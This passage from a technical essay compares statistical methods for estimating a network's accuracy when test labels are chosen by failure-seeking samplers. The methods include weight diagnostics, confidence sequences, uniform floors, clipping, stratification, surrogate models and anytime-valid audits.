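(Σ weights)²/Σ (weights²), summed over the labelled inputs.

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 when one of them dominates. In the example, 190 weights of 0.053 and ten weights of 19 give 200²/3,610, or about 11. This low value is visible from the start, before any jump in the estimate.

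*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions, and shows that importance sampling is accurate for any bounded quantity if n is much larger than ρ, the mean squared weight. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) shows conversely that for some quantities, a sample smaller than the divergence will probably produce a significant error. In the example, ρ is 18, and 200 draws is 11 times that. But these results measure accuracy by absolute error, which must be much smaller for a failure rate of 1% than for most quantities between 0 and 1.

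The figure of 11 is somewhat too low. The true standard error from the 200 draws is about what 21 random labels would give. The figure would be right if the flags had nothing to do with failures. The formula ignores where the failures are, so it misses the precision gained from half of them having tiny weights.

A worse problem arises when a run misses some inputs altogether because they are so unlikely to be drawn. In the three-part version of the example pool, SUPS takes only 0.5% of its draws from the 8,550 near-certain inputs. A run of 200 draws that includes one of them has an effective sample size of about 1.4. More than a third of runs include none, and their effective sample size is about 21. The diagnostic therefore looks best in runs that include no inputs from 86% of the pool. Testers can avoid this by dividing n by the average weight over the *whole* pool, which gives 1.4 in every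 run.

As an alternative to the observed variance, Chatterjee and Diaconis propose the expected value of

(largest weight)/(sum of the weights),

which a tester can find by simulating the sampler without any labels. They suggest a threshold such as 0.01. On Knuth's path problem the measure was above 0.2 with 1,000 draws, became fairly small around 10,000 and was tiny at 100,000.

The weights usually add up to about n, so this ratio is about the most that a single failure in the sample could add to the estimated failure rate. In the example, the ratio is about 0.1 after 200 draws, which matches the 9.5-point jump, and it falls to 0.01 after about 1,900. But a threshold of 0.01 still allows a one-point jump, which is as large as the network's failure rate. A tester who expects 99% accuracy should use a threshold closer to 0.001.

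Chatterjee and Diaconis give a counterexample to their own measure. Suppose one item out of N accounts for half of the total, but the sampler picks all items equally often. Until the sampler picks that item, all the weights in the sample are equal and the ratio looks excellent. Checking the largest weight in the whole pool, not just in the sample, would reveal the problem.

A third diagnostic looks at how heavy the tail of the weights is. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights. With 200 draws they would use the largest 40. The fitted tail index k summarises how quickly very large weights become rare:

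- Below 1/2, the variance of the weights is finite, and below 1/3 the ordinary estimate is very stable.
- Between 1/2 and 1, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. Up to about 0.7, they still got useful estimates after smoothing the largest weights.
- Above 0.7, convergence was too slow to be practical and the error estimates were unreliable.

Estimates can be unstable even with two ordinary exponential distributions. In one example, the weights have infinite variance, and the running estimates still had big jumps after 100,000 draws.

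The index k helps explain why confidence is a risky score for SUPS. Suppose the share of the pool with a risk score χ below x is proportional to x^a when x is small. SUPS weights are proportional to 1/χ, so k = 1/(1 + a). If the scores are spread evenly down to zero, then a = 1 and k = 1/2, which is the borderline for infinite variance. If they are concentrated near zero, as an overconfident network's scores are, k is between 1/2 and 1. It exceeds 0.7 when a is below about 0.43.

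A finite pool has a largest weight as long as every input has some chance of selection, so the variance is never infinite. The index describes how the weights behave up to that largest weight. It also assumes a smooth tail, so the fitted value would mean very little in the two-group example, where the weights are either 0.053 or 19. With few draws, the index can also miss a problem, because Vehtari and colleagues pull the estimate towards 0.5 to reduce noise. With 200 draws, the raw value must exceed 0.75 to trigger the warning at 0.7. Simulating many thousands of draws from the sampler mostly removes this difficulty and requires no labels.

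Testers should not apply the index only to the weighted results. During a false plateau, every large weight belongs to a correct prediction and is multiplied by zero, so the weighted results have no tail. For quantities that can be zero, Vehtari and colleagues recommend multiplying each weight by √(1 + z²) instead, where z is the quantity's value. This preserves the large weights even when z is zero.

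### Error estimates from a single run

The weight diagnostics indicate that an estimate may be unreliable, but they don't measure its error. Berrada and colleagues tried to estimate the error from a single run using a bootstrap. They draw n losses at random, with replacement, from the run's n weighted losses and average them. They repeat this 1,000 times and use the variance of the averages as their estimate of the squared error.

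To test the bootstrap estimate, they ran active testing 100 times and compared the estimate with the actual mean squared error. It was unreliable below 100 labels and usually good above that. They also calculated an approximate 95% interval for the estimated error. In the introduction, they report that these intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, but in the results section they report about 94% for a strong majority of runs with at least 100 labels.

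Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that the bootstrap treats the weighted losses as independent, although each draw without replacement depends on the earlier ones. Berrada and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their estimator has no convergence guarantee. However, the dependence is a minor issue when the sample is small and the pool is large.

The false plateau is a much bigger problem. With enough repetitions, the bootstrap variance of an average is v, the observed variance that Chatterjee and Diaconis criticised. Resampling a run that contains no unflagged failure cannot produce one, so in the example pool the bootstrap would also return 0.11 points. The good results of Berrada and colleagues are believable for the logarithmic loss they used, where every label contributes to the estimate, but they are weak evidence about right-or-wrong accuracy for a network that rarely fails.

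Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derive confidence intervals with a better theoretical foundation. They prove that the error of their estimator, which includes LURE as a special case, approaches a normal distribution as the number of labels grows. The proof requires that no remaining input's selection probability falls below a fixed multiple of 1/N, and that the average variance per step converges to a positive limit. In experiments with up to 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions, intervals designed to contain the true value 90% of the time eventually did so on the datasets shown.

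The 95% sampler satisfies the condition on selection probabilities, since no input's probability falls below 1/19 of the average. That doesn't make its interval reliable at 200 labels, because the interval relies on a variance computed from the observed results, and the theorem only describes what happens as the number of labels grows. The paper's experiments also used squared error and cross-entropy, which are rarely zero. The paper lists guarantees for small budgets as future work.

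### Intervals that allow constant checking

Stopping when the running estimate looks good can also make an ordinary 95% confidence interval unreliable, even with random sampling. The interval is designed for a sample size chosen in advance. If the tester checks it after every label, the chance that it misses the true accuracy at least once can be far above 5%.

A confidence sequence fixes this by giving an interval for each sample size. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true value, so the tester can stop at any time for any reason. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct these sequences for a finite pool, where the intervals can shrink faster because each label leaves fewer inputs unknown. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) extends the idea to audits that are more likely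 to sample some records than others. According to that paper, most confidence sequences depend on assumptions about the moments of the data, though newer ones relax these for heavy-tailed data.

These guarantees avoid the false plateau because they allow for results that have not appeared yet. The price is width. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build on, uses only the range of possible results. For a fixed sample of 200, the 95% margin is

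range × √(ln 40/(2 × 200)) ≈ range × 0.096.

Under simple random sampling, the range is 1 and the margin is 9.6 points. For the 95% sampler, the range is 19 and the margin is 182 points, so the interval excludes no possible accuracy. Allowing continuous checking makes the interval even wider. Empirical-Bernstein intervals, which also use the observed variance, are usually much narrower, but they still include a term proportional to the largest possible weight divided by n, which is also the size of the jump in the estimate.

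A better interval formula would not help much, because with only ten labels from the unflagged group, accuracies down to about 75% remain plausible. No valid interval can exclude them without assuming something about the risk score.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, present a method that lets an auditor choose inputs in any way and stop at any time. They accept that such a sample cannot reliably estimate average accuracy, and instead test whether the system has a failure mode, meaning a subgroup of at least a given size whose accuracy is below a threshold.

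In this test, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the chosen subgroup is below the threshold. If no such subgroup exists, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore valid evidence of a failure mode, however the auditor chose the inputs.

This suits the example pool well. Suppose the threshold is 95% accuracy and the auditor bets that the network is only 90% accurate on the flagged group, which is 5% of the pool. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. The network does fail on 10% of this group, so the money grows by about 2% per label and typically reaches 20 after about 145 flagged labels. The aggressive sampler collects 190, so its run can establish that the network has a weak spot even though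 it cannot support a useful accuracy estimate.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on science questions with a simulated weakness in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it with 15 to 25 labels. They also audited a language model that extracts patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. An auditor that wasn't told the categories learned from earlier results to sample the weak ones most often.

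Declaring that a system has passed is much harder. The auditor must set a budget of m labels in advance, and Zhou and colleagues prove that before label m, a valid test's rate of correct passes cannot exceed its permitted rate of false passes. Even after all m labels are collected, a pass means only that this auditor did not find a weak subgroup. In their experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a failure mode.

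## Ways to reduce the variance

In the example pool, the sampler that takes 95% of its draws from flagged inputs has a standard error of 2.18 points, nearly all of it due to the weight of 19 on unflagged failures. A tester can prevent such large weights by sampling differently, shrink them afterwards, which adds some bias, or use predictions so that the estimate depends less on each label.

### A floor of uniform draws

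The simplest remedy is to make a share ε of the draws by simple random sampling and the rest with the failure-seeking sampler. If that sampler's own selection probability is π₀, the combined probability is

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + ε/N.

This is at least ε/N for every input, so no weight 1/(Nπ) can exceed 1/ε. A limit on the variance follows directly. The square of a weighted result is the result times itself, and one of those two factors is at most 1/ε, so

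E[(weight·z)²] ≤ (1/ε) · E[weight·z] = θ/ε,

and therefore

Var(θ̂) ≤ (θ/ε − θ²)/n.

Dividing this by the variance of simple random sampling, θ(1 − θ)/n, gives (1/ε − θ)/(1 − θ), which is close to 1/ε when failures are rare. With a 20% floor, the tester needs at most about five times as many labels as with random sampling, however bad the risk score is. The worst case occurs when the failure-seeking draws never land on a failure.

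Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling and credit it to Tim Hesterberg. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) traces a general form of the bound to Hesterberg's 1988 work. That general form reduces to the bound above when every result is 0 or 1. DeepEST sets a floor of this kind by making 20% of its draws uniformly.

The table adds a floor to the 95% sampler, with 200 labels.

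| Uniform floor | Failures found, on average | One unflagged failure adds | Standard error | Upper limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 9.5 points | 2.18 points | – |
| 5% | 18.2 | 5.0 points | 1.58 points | 3.16 points |
| 10% | 17.3 | 3.4 points | 1.31 points | 2.23 points |
| 20% | 15.6 | 2.1 points | 1.02 points | 1.58 points |
| 50% | 10.5 | 0.95 points | 0.70 points | 1.00 points |

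A 20% floor removes more than three-quarters of the variance but finds three or four fewer failures. It doesn't remove the false plateau. About 78% of runs still contain no unflagged failure and overestimate the accuracy by about half a point. The floor has to be 50% to match random sampling in this pool, because the rest of the draws are so lopsided.

The floor also does little harm when the risk score is good. Because π is at least (1 − ε)π₀, a 20% floor can raise any weight, and therefore the sum Σ p/π, by at most a quarter. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out that the upper limit is lowest at ε = 1, which is plain random sampling, so testers can't use that limit to choose ε.

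*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) covers samplers that learn their probabilities from data. Its measure of error has two terms. One is proportional to 1/ε and increases as the learned probabilities get worse, and the other increases with the floor ε, so a better risk score calls for a smaller floor. The choice of floor varies a lot in practice. *Importance sampling squared for Bayesian inference in latent variable models* (2013) set it at 50% for one statistical model and dropped the method for another, where the estimates were strongly skewed even with bounded weights.

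He and Owen recommend fixing the number of each kind of draw in advance, for example 40 uniform draws and 160 others, instead of leaving the split to chance. This can't increase the variance, but in the example the reduction is only 0.14%.

### Flattening the risk scores

A floor adds the same amount to every selection probability. The tester can instead raise the probabilities to a power below 1, which pulls them all towards uniform:

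π ∝ π₀^(1 − ρ), for some ρ between 0 and 1.

This is the original sampler at ρ = 0 and simple random sampling at ρ = 1. The 95% sampler is 361 times as likely to pick a flagged input as an unflagged one. With ρ = 3/4, that ratio falls to the fourth root of 361, or 4.4, which is the ratio given by the square-root rule.

Flattening and floors differ more when the risk score takes many values. The next table uses the three-part pool, in which SUPS can produce an 85.5-point jump. The last column gives the standard error if the 50 unflagged failures were spread evenly over the unflagged inputs, so that the score did not predict failures within that group.

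| Selection proportional to | Failures found, on average | One near-certain failure adds | Standard error | Standard error, failures spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score (SUPS) | 19.4 | 85.5 points | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Risk score, 5% floor | 18.6 | 9.0 points | 0.95 points | 2.0 points |
| Risk score, 20% floor | 15.9 | 2.4 points | 0.72 points | 1.1 points |
| Square root of score | 14.3 | 2.3 points | 0.49 points | 1.0 points |
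| Square root, 10% floor | 13.1 | 1.7 points | 0.47 points | 0.89 points |
| Simple random | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 0.70 points | 0.70 points |

Even a 5% floor more than halves the standard error of SUPS, while reducing the number of failures found by less than one per run. Taking the square root of the score works better still. It finds seven times as many failures as random sampling and estimates the accuracy more precisely, at least if the score is informative among the unflagged inputs. But the square root alone doesn't limit the weights, and an input with a score of zero still has no chance of selection, so a tester should also keep a small floor.

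In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose ρ from the data. They work on a slightly different problem, estimating quantities such as a candidate's approval rate by using a model to predict the answers of people who weren't surveyed. The variance still depends on a sum like Σ p/π, with the model's expected squared error in place of p.

1. Collect labels for a "burn-in" sample, which counts towards the labelling budget.
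2. Use these labels to estimate how large the model's squared error is on each kind of input.
3. Choose the ρ that gives the lowest variance if the error estimates are off by the worst amount within a set tolerance.

The tolerance, set by cross-validation, matters because the error estimates may be as unreliable as the original scores. A large tolerance moves the method towards uniform sampling.

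They prove that choosing ρ this way gives a variance no higher than that of either uniform or uncertainty-based sampling, given many observations and error estimates that converge to the truth. On survey data from the 2020 US presidential election, uncertainty-based sampling did worse than uniform sampling when the model had little training data or the burn-in was short. The robust version matched or beat both in 500 trials. Using GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose texts for human annotators gave similar results. On the election data, as in the example pool, flattening also worked better than the mixture of uniform and targeted draws that defines a floor.

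The method is harder to apply to an accurate network. If the network is 99% accurate, a burn-in of 50 randomly chosen labeled examples has a 61% chance of containing no failures, which leaves the tester with no data for estimating where the failures are. Li, Zrnic and Candès also say that their procedure is sensitive to the tolerance. For such a network, a fixed square root and a fixed floor are probably safer than tuning.

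### Clipping large weights

A tester who has already collected the labels can clip the weights by replacing every weight above some limit c with c. Clipping shrinks the jumps but makes the estimate too optimistic, because it undercounts the failures that the sampler rarely finds.

Suppose the tester clips the 95% sampler's weights at 5. An unflagged failure then adds 2.5 points instead of 9.5. The average accuracy estimate rises from 99% to 99.37%, and the RMSE, which includes this bias, falls from 2.18 points to 0.69, which is about as good as random sampling. Clipping at 1 lowers the RMSE further, to 0.50 points.

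These figures make the method look better than it is. Unflagged failures make up only half a percent of this pool, so even ignoring the unflagged group would give an RMSE of 0.51 points. If the group contained 250 failures instead of 50, the true accuracy would be 97%, but the estimate clipped at 5 would average 98.8%. Its RMSE would be 2.2 points, compared with 1.2 for random sampling.

More labels don't reduce the bias from clipping, so in the original pool, random sampling becomes more accurate than the estimate clipped at 5 after about 230 labels. A 20% floor also limits the weights to 5 but leaves the estimate unbiased, so clipping makes sense mainly for samples already drawn without a floor.

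### Normalising the weights and averaging over orders

Hájek's normalised estimator divides the weighted failures by the sum of the weights instead of by n. One can work out roughly when this helps. To a first approximation, it changes the variance of a single draw by

θ² · (1 + average weight over the pool − 2 · average weight over the failures).

In the example, the average weight is 18.05 over the pool and 9.53 over the failures, so the bracket is 1 + 18.05 − 19.05 = 0. The standard error is 2.18 points with or without normalising. If the flags covered 90 of the 100 failures, the failures' average weight would drop to 1.9 and normalising would raise the variance by about 8%.

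Under this formula, normalising seems to suit failure-seeking samplers poorly. An effective sampler gives failures smaller weights than other inputs, which makes the bracket positive. The factor θ² keeps this effect small for accurate networks. Normalising also introduces a bias, about 0.04 points in the example, which shrinks as the sample grows.

Rao-Blackwell averaging, which DeepEST omits, removes the effect of the order in which inputs are drawn. For example, suppose a pool contains three inputs, A, B and C, and only C is a failure. The sampler picks A first with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and C with probability 0.1. The tester labels two inputs and, as in DeepEST, averages the estimates of the number of failures from each step.

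| Order of the draws | Probability | Estimates at the two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 0.150 | 0 and 4 | 2 |
| C, then A | 0.067 | 10 and 1 | 5.5 |

Both orders yield the same two labels, so the difference between 2 and 5.5 is noise from the order of the draws. Rao-Blackwell averaging replaces both estimates with 3.08, their average weighted by the probability of each order. *Design-unbiased statistical learning in survey sampling* (2020) shows that the estimate stays unbiased and that its variance falls by the variance between orders of the same sample, averaged over samples. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (2020) derives the averaged form of an estimator that, like DeepEST's, adds what is already known to a weighted draw from the rest.

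Averaging over every possible order takes a lot of computation, because two hundred labels have about 10³⁷⁵ orders. *Estimating Population Size with Link-Tracing Sampling* (2012) handles large samples by drawing orders at random with a Markov chain, which moves step by step from one order to another. In a large pool, averaging would help little, because it cannot make up for having labelled only ten unflagged inputs.

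### Choosing the number of labels in each group

Stratified sampling removes the chance variation in how many labels each group receives, but that variation hardly matters in the example. If the tester labels exactly 190 flagged and ten unflagged inputs, the variance is

0.05² · (0.1 × 0.9)/190 + 0.95² · (0.00526 × 0.99474)/10,

where 0.05 and 0.95 are the groups' shares of the pool. The standard error is again 2.18 points. The second term makes up 99.7% of the variance, and only more unflagged labels can reduce it.

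| Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 10 | 2.18 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.70 points |
| 36 | 164 | 0.59 points |
| 10 | 190 | 0.69 points |

Dividing the labels in proportion to group size (last row) barely improves on the 0.70 points of simple random sampling. So nearly all the benefit of the 36/164 split, which follows Neyman's rule, comes from how it allocates the labels.

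Liu and colleagues turned to stratified sampling in May 2026, after individual weights had failed for their language models. Their method puts questions in one group if all ten of the smaller model's answers agree, and divides the rest into four groups by how much the answers vary. It uses the average share of answers that agree with the most common one as p in Neyman's √(p(1 − p)). Every group gets at least one label, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

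Besides the reduction of up to 28% in mean squared error, the researchers report how many labels each method needed for the same precision.

| Questions | Random sampling | Approximate Neyman | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, academic subjects | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder reasoning | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench, questions about images | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

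The average saving is 22.9%. On MMLU-Redux, dividing the labels among the same five groups in proportion to group size gave a mean squared error 91.4% of that of random sampling. The paper's own rule reduced this to 83.7%, and a rule that used the target model's true results reduced it to 82.8%. With 3,000 runs per setting, the difference between 91.4% and 83.7% is larger than the noise, but the difference between 83.7% and 82.8% is not. About half of the gain therefore came from the groups and half from the allocation. The groups accounted for a smaller share of the gain in the example pool.

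These gains are modest but believable, and the study measured them with the mean squared error over thousands of runs, so rare bad runs count in full. A tester with a very accurate network would need to change the constant of 0.75 that the rule adds to each standard deviation. That constant is reasonable when the standard deviations are between 0.3 and 0.5, but in the example pool they are 0.30 and 0.07, so it would outweigh them. The flagged group would get only about 13 of the 200 labels, and the standard error would be 0.65 points instead of 0.59. The tester would find only about two failures, hardly more than with random sampling.

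### Active testing with a second model

All these remedies take the risk score as given. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, try to improve the score itself. They train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the correct label. For plain accuracy, the risk score becomes

χ = 1 − (surrogate's probability for the class that the network predicted).

Computing risk scores with a separate surrogate model can help with the confident mistakes that cause the largest jumps. Suppose a network classifies a closed-top 4 as a 9 with a confidence of 0.999, so its own risk score is 0.001. If the average score is 0.01, this mistake has a weight of 10. If a surrogate assigns the 9 a probability of only 0.6, the score rises to 0.4 and the weight falls to 0.025. Using the network as its own surrogate can't provide this correction because the predictions are identical, and Kossen and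 colleagues advise against it unless computing time is very limited. They suggest combining several networks, or using a different type of model, such as a random forest, whose mistakes are less likely to coincide with the network's.

The estimator is LURE, which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth had developed for choosing training data. It averages the same kind of step-by-step estimates as DeepEST. DeepEST counts all the steps equally, while LURE multiplies step m by

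N(N − n)/((N − m)(N − m + 1)).

With 200 labels from a pool of 10,000, this factor rises from 0.98 at the first step to 1.02 at the last. The factors make the average weight of a label exactly 1 at every position in the sequence, which is why the name includes "levelled". In a large pool the two estimators are nearly the same, so LURE has the same jumps if the surrogate badly underestimates a risk.

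The tester can retrain the surrogate as labels come in, but only the later draws benefit. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that poor early weights persist and can raise the variance considerably. For example, an unflagged failure found at draw 5 with a weight of 19 keeps roughly that weight even if the surrogate later learns that such failures are common. The paper's alternative uses no weights and instead averages the surrogate's predicted loss over every input in the pool. This removes the jumps, but any error in the surrogate directly affects the estimate.

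Berrada and colleagues reduced the computation needed for active testing of language models by not retraining the surrogate. They give it a few labelled examples in its prompt and then leave it fixed. Across four text-classification tasks and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in the error of the estimated logarithmic loss was 32% relative to random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size, and the method still worked when it used the surrogate's own uncertainty in place of the larger model's predictions. The weight-free estimator did much worse in most settings, as one would expect, because with a fixed surrogate its estimate stays the same no matter how many labels the tester collects.

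### Subtracting a predicted result

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues use predictions in the estimate as well as in the sampling. In Prediction-Powered Active Testing, published in July 2026, another model (the proxy) first labels the whole pool. For right-or-wrong accuracy, write z̃ = 1 where the proxy disagrees with the network and z̃ = 0 elsewhere, and let θ̃ be the average of z̃ over the pool. The method then applies the LURE weights to

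z − λ(z̃ − θ̃)

instead of z. The bracket averages zero over the pool, so for any λ fixed in advance the estimate remains unbiased, even if the proxy is useless. When the proxy correctly predicts a failure and λ = 1, the 1 in z cancels the 1 in z̃ and only the small number θ̃ remains. A large weight then has almost nothing to multiply.

Suppose a proxy for the example pool misses 20 of the 100 failures and raises 20 false alarms, with both kinds of error split evenly between the flagged and unflagged groups. Subtracting the proxy with λ = 1 lowers the standard error of the 95% sampler from 2.18 to 1.41 points. It lowers that of simple random sampling from 0.70 to 0.45 points, so random sampling with a good proxy would have a smaller standard error than any allocation of labels between the two groups without the proxy.

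Such a proxy is hard to find for an accurate network. With λ = 1 and random draws, the method helps only if the proxy makes fewer mistakes about which predictions fail than there are failures. For a 99% accurate network, the proxy must therefore be roughly 99% accurate or better. If it instead catches half of the failures and raises 150 false alarms, the standard error of random sampling rises to 1.00 points. The best λ for this proxy is about 0.25, which gives a standard error of 0.66 points.

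Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest setting λ to 1 for a strong proxy and 1/2 for a moderate one, or estimating λ and updating the estimate as labels arrive. Updating introduces a bias that shrinks as the sample grows. They also add a small uniform floor. Their variance bound resembles the one for the floor alone, with the mean square of the adjusted results in place of θ. The two remedies work well together because the floor limits the weights and the proxy shrinks the results that the weights multiply.

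In 1,000 tests on each of four tabular datasets and two image collections, the method had a lower median squared error than random sampling and plain LURE in almost every case. The exception was Tiny-ImageNet, one of the image collections, where λ = 1 did about as well as random sampling. Random sampling beat plain LURE on both image collections, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The gain for right-or-wrong accuracy has not yet been measured.

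### Learning from the results of other models

ProEval, which Huang and colleagues released in April 2026, uses no weighting. It starts from other models' results on the same questions. The same models tend to fail certain groups of questions, so a model's result on one question helps predict its results on others in the group. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown value from correlated ones and gives an uncertainty for each prediction, combines these earlier results with the new labels. The estimated failure rate is the average prediction over all the questions.

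ProEval uses the same Gaussian process to estimate the failure rate and to find failures, but it picks questions differently for each. To estimate the failure rate, it picks the question that most reduces the uncertainty of the average. To find failures, it picks the question with the most uncertain result among those the tested model may well fail. It can also have a language model write new questions that resemble the hardest ones.

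ProEval estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate on nine benchmarks, using labels for 1% of the questions in each. Its best-performing family of estimates missed the true rate by 0.2 to 6.7 points, while random sampling missed by 4.0 to 10.8 points on average. On four benchmarks, random sampling and active testing needed 8 to 65 times as many labels as ProEval to come within one point of the true rate. When looking for failures, ProEval succeeded two to five times as often as other methods that generate questions.

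The label counts probably overstate the advantage because they record when an estimate *first* comes within a point of the truth, which can happen by luck before the estimate moves away again. ProEval sometimes came that close after one or two labels, so nearly all the information came from the history of the other models.

Using the history of a badly matched model raised the error by up to 100 times, so ProEval groups models with similar results and gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three. When no model had a history on the benchmark, a version that relied on similar wording beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks, but on one of the others its estimate was off by 26 points. Huang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, but they assume that the new model's results follow the same pattern as the old ones. The weighted estimators don't need this assumption.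 A hospital with its own scans and a single network has no comparable history, and a new model may fail in ways that none of the earlier ones did.

### Splitting the budget

The tester can also avoid the conflict between the two aims by splitting the labels between a simple random sample, which alone determines the accuracy estimate, and a search for failures. Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST to serve both aims with one set of labels because labelling is expensive, so the value of a split depends on how many labels it wastes.

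Suppose the search picks only flagged inputs from the example pool. The last column of the table gives the standard error of a joint design that finds the same number of failures on average but uses all 200 labels in the weighted estimate.

| Random sample | Search | Failures found, on average | Standard error, split | Standard error, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 6.5 | 0.81 points | 0.61 points |
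| 100 | 100 | 11.0 | 0.99 points | 0.72 points |
| 40 | 160 | 16.4 | 1.57 points | 1.12 points |

The joint design is more precise in every case, and the split design needs nearly twice as many labels to reach the same precision. With a 100/100 split, both designs label about 95 unflagged inputs. But the split design estimates the flagged group's failure rate from only the five or so flagged inputs in the random sample and ignores the search results for that group.

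If the search drew its inputs at random from the flagged group, the tester can recover this information afterwards. The balance heuristic, a rule from computer graphics that He and Owen discuss, sets each label's weight from its average selection probability over the two parts, whichever part it came from. With 100 draws of each kind, a flagged failure gets a weight of 0.095 and an unflagged one gets 2, and the standard error drops from 0.99 to 0.72 points. The combined sample is then the same as a joint design with a 50% floor.

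Pooling the labels this way is very unlikely to hurt precision. With a floor of ε, the variance is at most (θ/ε − θ²)/n, while a random sample of εn labels alone has variance (θ/ε − θ²/ε)/n. These are almost equal when failures are rare, so even with a useless risk score, the pooled estimate is about as precise as one from the random part alone.

Splitting the labels between a random sample and a targeted search is still the better choice when the search has no known selection probabilities. Examples include a tester who works down the list from the riskiest input, an expert who follows hunches, an auditor who changes direction after each result, and a program that writes new questions. No one can weight the labels from these searches correctly, but they can't distort the random sample. The random sample also allows an ordinary Wilson interval, which avoids the problems caused by the false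 plateau. For example, one failure among 100 random labels gives an interval of 94.6% to 99.8% for the accuracy.
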